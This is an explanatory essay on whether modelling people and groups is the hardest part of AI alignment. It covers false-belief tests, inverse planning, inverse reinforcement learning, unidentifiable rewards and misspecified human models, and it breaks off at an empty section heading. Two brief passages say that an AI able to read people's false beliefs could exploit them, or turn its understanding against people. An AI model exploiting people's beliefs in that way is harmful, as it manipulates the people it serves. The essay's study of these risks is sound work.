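# Theory of mind and AI alignment: is modelling people and groups the hardest part?

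## The claim and what it would take to make it true

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do. AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what the people it serves intend or value. A recurring view is that alignment depends on theory of mind, because a system cannot serve people it does not understand. The strongest version of this view is that modelling people, especially changing groups and the leaders who steer them, is harder than any other part of alignment, including the formal work that mathematicians and physicists do. Others, including the alignment researcher Nate Soares, expect a capable AI to understand people anyway and think the difficulty is getting it to act on that understanding.

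Suppose a union of hospital workers uses an AI assistant to draft letters, brief negotiators and answer members' questions. A leadership election is three weeks away. The general secretary wants to accept the employer's pay offer, and her challenger is campaigning to reject it. Someone at head office tells the assistant to do what the union wants.

The assistant needs a model of the person who typed that. He may mean "follow last spring's conference resolution", or "stay out of the election", or, if he owes his job to the general secretary, "help her win". It also needs a model of the union, which has forty thousand members who disagree, an executive committee, a rulebook and that resolution. These support different actions, and by next month they may support others. Leaders can also change members' minds. After a good speech by the challenger on Thursday, members who would have accepted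 the offer on Wednesday could refuse it. An accurate survey on Wednesday would miss this, so the assistant would have to predict what the challenger will say and how members will respond.

### The Sally–Anne test

Psychologists test the simplest part of this ability with two dolls. The LessWrong post *humans are alignment generators* describes a version in which a child watches one doll, Sally, put a marble in her basket and leave the room. The other doll, Anne, then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. A child without a theory of mind points to the box, where the marble is, while a child who can keep Sally's beliefs apart from the facts points to the basket.

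*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "theory of mind" to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether a chimpanzee had one. It credits the false-belief test to Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who found in 1983 that typically developing four-year-olds could take another's perspective. In Simon Baron-Cohen's studies of the mid-1980s, autistic children tended to report what they themselves believed. Children usually come to understand false beliefs reliably at five or six. Second-order theory of mind, predicting what one person thinks about what another person thinks, comes later, and even adults struggle with the higher orders. Union elections involve many such beliefs about beliefs. For example, a challenger's campaign may rest on what members believe the general secretary privately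 thinks of a strike.

The test leaves out working out what someone wants, which matters a good deal for alignment. The child can assume Sally wants her marble and has to work out only what she believes. An AI assistant often has to work out the desire instead. It may know every clause of the pay offer and still not know what a given member wants from it.

The ability to model people also doesn't guarantee good intentions. An assistant that can tell which members hold a false belief about the offer can correct the belief or exploit it. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) therefore treats theory of mind in language models as both an opportunity and a risk.

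### Alignment, values and formal problems

To call a system "aligned", we have to say what it is aligned to. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five candidates: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. In the union, these differ. The instruction is the typed sentence, and the intention is what the man at head office meant by it. The members' preferences are what they would choose in a ballot today. Their interests might include a pension clause that most of them have not read. Their values might include solidarity with the cleaners, whom the offer leaves out.

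Human values here are what people care about, including outcomes they have never faced or thought of. Few union members will have considered whether software should write a strike notice, but many would care if it did. Researchers do not agree on a theory of what values are. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines 100 commonly cited papers to identify the theories that researchers assume without stating. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) makes the narrower criticism that some of the research assumes values are static or singular. In a union in the middle of an election, values differ between members and change over time.

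A formal problem is stated exactly enough for a rule to check a proposed answer. Counting the ballots under the union's rulebook is a formal problem, but finding out what the union wants is not, because people can still disagree about the answer after seeing all the evidence. Formal problems can still be hard. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that no general procedure can decide whether an AI system able to run any computation has a given non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. Some formal problems in alignment therefore have no fully general solution, so it would take a strong argument to show that modelling people is harder.

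### Who has to do the modelling

"Alignment requires modelling people" can describe a task for the AI system or a task for the researchers who build it.

If the task falls to the AI, the system itself must represent what people believe and want. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further for high-stakes decisions. They want systems to reason as their users do, not merely make the same choices, and they report survey data in which many users called this "essential" when the AI's reasons mattered to them. The survey is evidence about what would make people willing to rely on a system, but it does not settle whether such a system would be better aligned. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) claims that before values can be compared, each side's picture of the situation must be in a form that the other can process. In the union, for example, two members who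 seem to disagree about fairness may only have different ideas of what the offer contains.

If the task falls to the researchers, the people they most need to understand are often those who train and supervise the AI. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the data to overseeing the finished system. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and the limits of supervisors' expertise. *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) proposes treating alignment as a social science problem. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had made a similar call for social scientists in AI safety some years earlier. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025),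 a review, lists psychology, law, philosophy and the humanities among the fields that alignment researchers have drawn on.

The AI's task and the researchers' task call for different evidence. A language model might pass every false-belief test even though its makers don't know how raters judge long answers when they are tired. Researchers might also fix the raters' working conditions and get better training data for a system that has no theory of mind. The argument below is mainly about what the AI must model. The researchers' task is central to whether modelling people deserves its own research field.

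### Three claims

Three claims tend to travel together, and they need separate names.

- **The prerequisite claim:** an AI cannot be aligned unless it models people well.
- **The hardness claim:** modelling people and groups is the hardest part of alignment, harder than its formal parts.
- **The separateness claim:** modelling people is a research problem of its own, which progress on other problems will not solve.

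Theory of mind could be necessary for alignment without being the hardest part. The union's assistant may need to understand the members and already do so, having learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, yet still pursue something else. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch who now runs the alignment company Softmax, makes this distinction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a podcast conversation with Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. Krier brings up an old example in which someone tells a robot to clean the room and it puts the baby in the trash. Shear says the robot received only a description of a goal and failed to infer the goal itself. He argues that people make this inference without noticing because they already have a good idea of what the speaker is likely to want, so they only have to work out "Which of the seven things that he wants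 is he indicating?" Shear treats it as a different failure when a system knows what the speaker meant but does something else because another goal competes. Better theory of mind would help with the first failure but not the second.

The hardness claim can also be true while the separateness claim is false. Modelling people might be the last thing AI systems learn to do well, but they might still learn it from more data and general training, without anyone working on it specifically.

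### Who states the prerequisite claim

A fairly technical version of the claim starts from how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the system then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Each comparison records only which answer the person preferred. Some AI safety researchers would like the system to treat it as evidence of the person's beliefs and desires, and so also infer why they preferred that answer.

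A union official may prefer a draft letter that calls the pay offer final because she believes it is final, or because she wants members to accept it and thinks the word will push them. If the employer then improves its offer, she would want a new letter if she had believed the old offer was final, but might not if she wanted members to accept. Her preference alone isn't enough to tell which reason she has. This is the Sally–Anne problem with the desire unknown as well as the belief. The proposal would also help with change over time, since a system that knows why someone preferred something may be able to predict when she will stop. The proposal seems right about what current training discards, but it does not establish that a system must work out the missing reasons before it can be aligned, because an assistant could also ask.

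Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, stated the prerequisite claim more bluntly. Models of the time were easy to trick and did badly in social situations, from which Hewson inferred that they probably could not work out what others were thinking. If they do not understand that people have thoughts, he asked, "how can we expect them to understand we have values?" His remedy had two parts. The system would first acquire theory of mind in stages modelled on human and animal development, from controlling its own movements to imitation and empathy. It would then get an objective that he called kindness, which in slightly simplified notation is

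$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{j}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}R_j(a^j_k)\right]$$

Here *a* is the system's next action, *j* runs over every individual the system knows of, and *R<sub>j</sub>* is that individual's reward function, which scores how well things are going by that person's own standards, given what he or she does at each time *k*. The factor *γ* makes later rewards count less. In words, the system should act so that everyone it knows of does as well as possible from now on.

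Hewson included the kindness term because he did not think understanding was enough. He warned that the ability to infer others' thoughts could work against people if the system had other aims. So even this direct statement of the prerequisite claim gives little support to the hardness claim. His proposal also has the system estimate other people's reward functions by assuming they resemble its own, which is doubtful. An assistant that pays no rent, for example, would struggle to judge from its own case how a night porter feels about a pay cut. And the formula only adds up individuals, with no term for the union as a body or for a leader who changes what the others want.

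### The argument in full

To get from the prerequisite claim to the hardness claim takes more premises. The argument runs:

1. Alignment requires an accurate model of what people value.
2. The values that matter belong largely to groups, which change and which leaders steer.
3. Modelling these groups and leaders is harder than solving formal problems.
4. The rest of alignment is easier than this modelling, or depends on it.

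The conclusion is that modelling people and groups is the hardest part of alignment.

How accurate the model in premise 1 has to be depends on the system's job and on what alignment is meant to achieve. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. A crude picture of the members is enough for an assistant that only proofreads leaflets, but not for one that negotiates for them. Many safety researchers would settle for an AI that does not deceive, does not seize power and accepts correction, which seems to require less knowledge of what people value than serving them well does. Großmann raises a more basic objection, doubting that human values form a stable target at all. If they do not, there is nothing fixed for a model to represent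 accurately.

Several writers defend the part of premise 2 about groups. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, wants AI systems to align with the shared and changing norms of human societies instead of with preferences extracted from individuals. Softmax's *scaling alignment* presents the stronger idea that a group can have goals that are not simply the sum of its members' goals. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a podcast recorded in July 2025, Shear argues that an aligned system has to keep learning because "what my family is, what America is" keeps changing. These arguments draw on how societies work, and none of them measures how much of what matters to people belongs to groups. They hardly mention leaders. Some alignment researchers also think that most of the difficulty is already present when aligning AI with a single person, in which case premise 2 would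 add little to it.

Premise 3 has more conviction than evidence behind it. A comment under the Effective Altruism Forum post *FLI report policymaking in the pause* warns against leaving alignment to "hardcore-quantitative people" who know little about ordinary humans. That worry is about who does the work, and it could be sound even if the mathematics were the harder half. The premise also assumes that modelling groups and solving formal problems are different activities. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit writes that alignment research lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents composed of other agents, such as a union composed of members, and he sees this gap as critical. If he is right, part of the difficulty of modelling groups is itself formal.

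Premise 4 is not enough to support the conclusion. If the rest of alignment depends on modelling people, then modelling has to come first, but the parts that depend on it could still be harder. The conclusion follows only if the rest is easier, and the rest includes more than formal problems. Even if the assistant knew exactly what every member, official and candidate wanted, it would still need to know whose wishes count when the members want the offer and the executive does not. Großmann calls this the normative problem and distinguishes it from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. The rulebook may settle the matter, but only for someone who has already decided that the rulebook outranks the members.

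No author appears to have put all four premises together, with leaders included, so the argument here is reconstructed from views that different people hold. Shear comes closest. He thinks that theory of mind is necessary, that groups matter most and that they never stop changing. But he also says that for his own approach the remaining problem is "almost entirely engineering", and his company is looking for a mathematical theory of how groups align, which is hard to reconcile with premise 3. Few people start from groups. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of the field, lists Shear, Kulveit and Richard Ngo among them and estimates the total at five to ten full-time researchers.

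## Inferring what one person values from what they do

The first premise of the argument is that alignment requires an accurate model of what people value. The easiest test is whether an AI can infer one person's values from her behaviour while those values stay the same. If it can't, it is very unlikely to infer the values of a union of forty thousand people, with its factions, elections and persuasive leaders.

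### Running a planner backwards

People make this inference about one another all the time, and psychologists have a formal account of how they might do it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the idea that people act roughly rationally: given what they believe, they tend to choose actions that get them what they want at little cost. An observer who can work out what someone with a given goal would do can then reverse the calculation and ask which goal best explains the actions she has seen. This is inverse planning, and it uses Bayes' rule:

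$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{actions, environment})\ \propto\ P(\text{actions}\mid\text{goal, environment})\times P(\text{goal}\mid\text{environment})$$

The last term is the prior, or how probable the goal seemed before the person did anything. The term before it is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and rescales the results so they add up to one. Baker and colleagues assume a planner who usually takes the best available action but sometimes takes a worse one, and a single number sets how often this happens.

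In a test of the idea, 16 people watched short animations of an "alien", a dot crossing a grid towards one of three marked goals. A wall blocked the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation stopped partway and the viewer rated how likely each goal was. In some animations the dot's path round the wall suited two goals equally well, and viewers were unsure until it took a step towards one of the two. The model's probabilities shifted at the same points. The version of the model that best fitted the viewers' ratings allowed the alien to change goals on the way.

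The experiment is good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, at least in mazes. It is weaker evidence about how they infer values, because a goal here was just a place on a grid, and the model left out false beliefs by treating the aliens as knowing the whole maze. Baker and colleagues call the general problem "ill-posed", meaning that the evidence alone does not single out one answer, and they think solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what minds contain.

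The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, has an example with a false belief in it. Ben picks up a can of anchovies in a shop. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains tuna. Suppose an AI starts out 90 per cent sure that Ben wants tuna and gives anchovies the other 10 per cent. It thinks a tuna-lover has a 0.2 chance of mistaking the can. Someone who wants anchovies, or who has made that mistake, picks up the can with probability 0.9, and anyone else does so with probability 0.05. A tuna-lover's overall chance of picking it up is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and Bayes' rule gives

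$$P(\text{wants anchovies}\mid\text{picks up can})=\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.22}=\frac{0.09}{0.288}\approx0.31$$

The AI has tripled its estimate, but by its calculation Ben is still more likely than not to want tuna. The most likely explanation, with a probability of about 0.56, is that he wants tuna and is mistaken about the can.

That answer depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If tuna-lovers mistake the can only one time in twenty, the same observation makes it slightly more likely than not that Ben wants anchovies (0.52). Watching him for longer helps only if the AI also knows what kind of mistake he makes. Return to the original error rate, and suppose he picks up anchovies again next week. If each mistake is independent of the last, the probability that he wants anchovies rises to 0.65. If he has a lasting false belief about what the label means, it rises only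 to 0.35, and further trips to the shop will never raise it above 0.36.

Leaving beliefs out of the model is worse. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for modelling how people choose routes and activities, warns that the inferred reward can then mix the person's beliefs with their preferences. An AI that doesn't account for people misreading labels would conclude that Ben likes anchovies. The same thing can happen when people rate an AI's work. A union official may approve a letter because she believes the assistant checked its figures, in which case we learn little from her approval about how she feels about unchecked figures. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the evaluator believes the AI has done, so that the system can interpret her feedback in light of that belief.

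Modelling people's limits can also make it possible to infer their goals from their failures. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built a system that models a person as planning a little, acting, and then planning again. It can infer a goal from a poor sequence of actions as well as from a good one, but it has to assume how people fall short.

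### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists call their version of this inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The system then looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents reward functions that would let them act successfully.

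Engineers have since used inverse reinforcement learning to guide self-driving cars. As long as the car drives well, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward is what the human driver really wanted. Alignment needs the method to find out someone's true preferences, so the reward itself has to be right. Skalse and Abate (2022) distinguish these two uses in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

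To get from behaviour to reward, the method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. A common one is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here *Q\*(s, a)* is the total future reward the person can expect if she takes action *a* in situation *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. The number *β* sets how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. When *β* is zero she acts at random, and when it is high she nearly always does what is best for her.

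Even if this model is exactly right, behaviour does not fix the reward. Take any reward function *R*<sub>1</sub> and build another from it:

$$R_2=R_1+\gamma\,\Phi(\text{next situation})-\Phi(\text{current situation})$$

Here *Φ* gives each situation any number we like, and *γ*, the discount factor, again makes later rewards count less. When the person leaves a situation, she loses whatever she gained from *Φ* by arriving there. Over a whole lifetime the extra terms cancel, except for one that depends only on where she started. Someone with *R*<sub>2</sub> therefore ranks every plan exactly as someone with *R*<sub>1</sub> does, and acts the same way. Researchers call this change potential shaping.

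*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) calls the failure to identify the reward "a fact about the model", so a better statistical technique would not remove it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves a noisily rational person's behaviour the same, apart from changes to the reward in situations she never encounters.

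This ambiguity does little harm while the AI acts in the setting where it watched her, since all the candidate rewards lead to the same plans there. It can do harm when the setting changes, although watching her in several settings narrows the candidates. The inference can be fairly precise if researchers are willing to trust a behavioural model. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh their own interests against other people's in simple games, reports recovering the values behind their choices in fine detail and with well-calibrated uncertainty.

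### When the observer doesn't know how the person goes wrong

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that the observer has a behavioural model. It describes a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy *π*, so that *p(R) = π*. The planner contains her good sense as well as her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. The paper then assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The observer can therefore predict what the person would do in every situation, and only has to work out which part of her behaviour comes from *R* and which from *p*.

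Behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's reward function. For any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) produces the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Scientists who face many explanations for the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. By that measure some absurd explanations are very simple, so Occam's razor does not rule them out.

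| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to pick up exactly that can at that moment |
| Fully anti-rational: always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | He wanted to do anything except pick up the can |
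| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wanted nothing |

Any correct explanation must contain enough information to generate the person's policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy itself. Each explanation in the table consists of the policy plus a few extra instructions and is therefore close to the minimum length.

A sensible explanation seems to need much more detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number let those digits affect what they will pay for goods. A full account of someone's errors would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. They prove only that the absurd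 ones are short, in any programming language that can express a handful of basic operations briefly.

They also prove that every explanation has a mirror image of about the same length. Reversing every score in the reward function, and also reversing the planner so that it pursues the opposite of its reward, leaves the behaviour unchanged. So if a sensible account says that Ben wants tuna and occasionally misreads labels, another account, about as simple, says that he hates tuna and goes wrong nearly all the time. Simplicity gives the AI no reason to prefer the first account, and if it picks the second, it will try to keep tuna away from him.

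An observer can get around this problem by making what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer can't derive these from behaviour alone, but they can be quite ordinary. If we assume that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, we can rule out the anti-rational and indifferent planners. If we also assume that people mostly care about outcomes, and not about performing exactly the movements they perform, we can rule out the fully rational explanation in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone has behaved irrationally, and infer that we must already share such assumptions.

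We could also look inside the person's head. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't hold those cards. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does. If we could read the procedure she follows, we would see whether she estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. But we would first have to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent his manner, and that requires interpretation too.

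The previous section suggested that an assistant could ask people what they want. The theorem applies to their answers too, because answering a question is also behaviour. To learn from what Ben says about tuna, the AI has to assume that he usually tells the truth and usually knows what he wants. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the theorem gives no reason to reject them, but it shows that they have to come from somewhere other than Ben's behaviour.

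### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks this problem remains "wide open".

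Christiano calls the model of people's errors "the main affair". More accurate models are usually better in machine learning, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate her, mistakes included. To do better for her than she could do for herself, the AI has to know which parts of her behaviour to leave out, and it can't learn that just by predicting her accurately. An AI could be certain that Ben will take the anchovies and still not know whether to stop him. Christiano doubts that writing down a model of errors would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour, and suspects that cognitive scientists may eventually conclude that the question was never well defined.

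He accepts that the method works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple account of their errors is enough. He does not expect it to work for designing a city or running a company. He also expects ordinary progress in AI to make systems fairly good at predicting people, so he is interested in what would still be missing.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks alignment will follow from better prediction of human behaviour. It matters most for an AI that infers once what someone wants and then pursues it with little further contact. An assistant that takes on limited tasks and checks as it goes can deal with possible mistakes one at a time. For example, it can ask Ben whether he meant to buy tuna, which requires only the modest assumption that he will look at the can before replying.

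### How wrong the model can be

Nobody expects a perfect behavioural model, since a complete one would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology, as Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The practical question is whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong or wildly wrong inferences about a person's values.

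In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved both encouraging and discouraging results about inferring a person's values with an imperfect model of how they act. The discouraging result applies where actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose values an observer using the model would get badly wrong. The example is rather contrived, because the person departs from the model only at the exact actions the observer recorded.

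The good news is a bound on the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\right]$$

Here *θ\** stands for the numbers that describe the person's true reward and *θ̃* for the inferred ones. The right-hand side measures how far the assumed behaviour *π̃* differs from her real behaviour *π\**, so halving that difference halves the bound. The positive constant *c* comes from a condition on behaviour, which is roughly that making something more rewarding must never make the person less inclined to choose it. For example, if she prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can break this condition.

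The researchers then ran experiments, first with simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the role of chance, and then with ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the error in the inferred reward fell, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error could ruin the result. This is encouraging, although the "value" they were inferring was a single number, the position of the landing pad.

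Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which potential shaping usually rules out. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. Scoring tuna at 0.01 and anchovies at −0.01 is numerically very close to scoring them the other way round, but Ben would choose a different can under each. They prefer to measure how differently two reward functions rank plans.

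Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper showed that an observer who assumes a person is perfectly rational can infer the wrong values if the person departs from perfect rationality at all. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best plans for anyone who takes the best actions most often. Under either assumption, the observer can go wrong by using the wrong discount factor or misunderstanding how actions lead to outcomes. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct answer, but their 2024 paper proved that, however small the error in the discount factor, some inferred reward functions are almost unrelated to the true ones.

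Potential shaping helps explain this. Two people whose rewards differ only by shaping with their true discount factor *γ* behave identically, so the observer attributes the same reward to both. If the observer uses a slightly different factor *γ′*, the shaping terms no longer cancel. The remainder is proportional to (*γ* − *γ′*) times *Φ*, and *Φ* can be arbitrarily large. The two people's rewards can therefore rank plans in nearly opposite ways when evaluated with *γ′*, so the observer must be badly wrong about at least one of them. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely, so no observer can count on knowing *γ* exactly.

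The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that a good inference isn't guaranteed across all conceivable reward functions, which include some with enormous values of *Φ* that perhaps nobody has. They suggest that ruling out such functions in advance might restore a guarantee, provided that the person's true reward function isn't ruled out too. That would be another assumption about what people could want. Hong and colleagues show that, for some plausible kinds of bias, improving the model improves the inference. Neither paper shows how errors would behave for something as varied as a person's whole set of values.

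The kind of error also matters. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared observers who knew what type of irrationality they were watching with observers who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong type harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted agent goes to a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one further off, and the observer concludes that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one.

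*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers observers who are wrong about what options a person had. A shopper who had no real chance to judge the cheaper package on its merits may seem to care about flashy packaging to an observer who assumes they did. In the most extreme case, the observer's estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. But some of these mistakes do much less harm than others, so a designer who isn't sure what options a person had can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

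### Values that no behaviour has shown

De Font-Reaulx raises a different difficulty, which is that people have preferences their behaviour has never shown. He would much prefer not to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so an AI that learned only from his behaviour would have to predict this preference. He calls this the value generalization problem, and it gets harder the more an AI can do. An AI that can affect almost anything has to predict how we would feel about outcomes that have never happened, whereas one that picks the next song only has to predict our taste in songs.

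Statistics can help where there are precedents. Spotify uses what similar listeners enjoyed to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. No comparable data exist for an unprecedented catastrophe, and many ordinary choices depend on circumstances too personal for averages to be much use.

De Font-Reaulx answers that we can infer values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, although he has never met him, because a scorpion would threaten his health and he presumably values that. In general, the value of an outcome *o* is whatever value it has for its own sake, *r(o)*, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

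$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

$$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)P(x\mid o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]-\big[V(x)P(x\mid\neg o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid\neg o)\big]$$

The first bracket is the value she expects if *o* happens, and the second is what she expects if it doesn't. The probabilities are the person's own. Take Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and not having it at zero, and thinks her risk is 0.1 with the vaccine and 0.4 without. If she gives vaccination no value for its own sake, it is worth

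$$(-100\times0.1)-(-100\times0.4)=-10+40=+30$$

Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine only because she wants to avoid the flu. If she knew she was immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. An AI that watched her get vaccinated and concluded that she simply likes vaccinations would miss this. De Font-Reaulx attributes this mistake to the habit of representing people's values as a single ranking, which can show that Miriam wants the vaccine but not that she wants it because of the flu.

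Knowing the structure doesn't remove the earlier ambiguities. Someone who values flu at −300 and thinks the vaccine cuts her risk by only 0.1 also arrives at +30. So does someone who doesn't mind flu but values being vaccinated for its own sake. To tell them apart, the AI needs evidence about what they believe. The formula also assumes that people's values follow from their beliefs and other values in the way it describes. If someone wants to be healthy and thinks exercise would help, but still sees no point in it, the AI has to decide whether she is making a mistake or wants something else more.

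What someone values can also depend on a false belief. Suppose Miriam wrongly believes that the vaccine does nothing and that her risk is 0.4 either way. Vaccination is then worth zero to her, but if the AI puts the true risk after vaccination, 0.1, into the same formula, it gets +30. With a good enough model of Miriam, the AI can calculate both values, but it still has to choose which to act on. De Font-Reaulx leaves this question open, using the example of someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. Telling him the facts seems the obvious first step, but if he didn't believe them, the AI would still have to decide whether to get him cigarettes.

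The method helps least with things people value for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's observation that a man will say he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. Everything the formula derives comes from ends like avoiding pain, and it can't derive the ends themselves. Avoiding pain is easy to guess, but other ends are harder. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes Liverpool scoring and the survival of the tiger, and many people who want tigers to survive want it for its own sake.

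Union members who have never considered whether software should write a strike notice are a good test of whether an AI can infer values. One might object because she expects the employer to challenge the notice in court, and an AI that knew her other aims could work that out. Another might feel that a strike notice ought to come from the people going on strike. She values this for its own sake, so the AI would have to hear it from her or recognise it from knowing other people like her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture the "thick" content of human values, roughly the descriptive detail in a word like "insulting". For example, a score of −40 for the notice would leave out what she finds wrong with it.

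Still, the method works best where mistakes would do the most harm. A catastrophe that nobody has imagined would damage health, safety and nearly everything else people are known to care about, so an AI could infer without any example that people would hate it.

### The formal side of the problem

Much of what makes a single person hard to model is formal, although the hardness claim contrasts modelling people with formal problems. It is a theorem that behaviour determines a reward only up to potential shaping, and another that simplicity cannot separate a person from her mirror image. Mathematicians can check both results by rule. Because the results belong to both the study of people and mathematics, it is difficult to say that one field is harder than the other.

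A proof that something can't be derived also doesn't show that it is hard to get in other ways. Euclid's parallel postulate doesn't follow from his other axioms, so geometers choose whether to assume it. Similarly, an AI can't prove which of Ben's actions are mistakes, but people in a supermarket make such judgements without much trouble. Choosing the assumptions well may still be hard for an AI that has to judge unfamiliar people in unfamiliar situations. The theorems don't settle how hard that is, or whether a system trained on what people write about one another has already learned the assumptions that people share.

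## How well AI systems model individual people

Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may have picked up the ordinary assumptions that inverse planning needs but can't derive, for example that shoppers sometimes misread labels. Researchers mostly test this by giving a model a short story and asking what someone in it believes or will do next. Fewer studies test whether models can predict what real people said or did.

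### The dispute of 2023 and 2024

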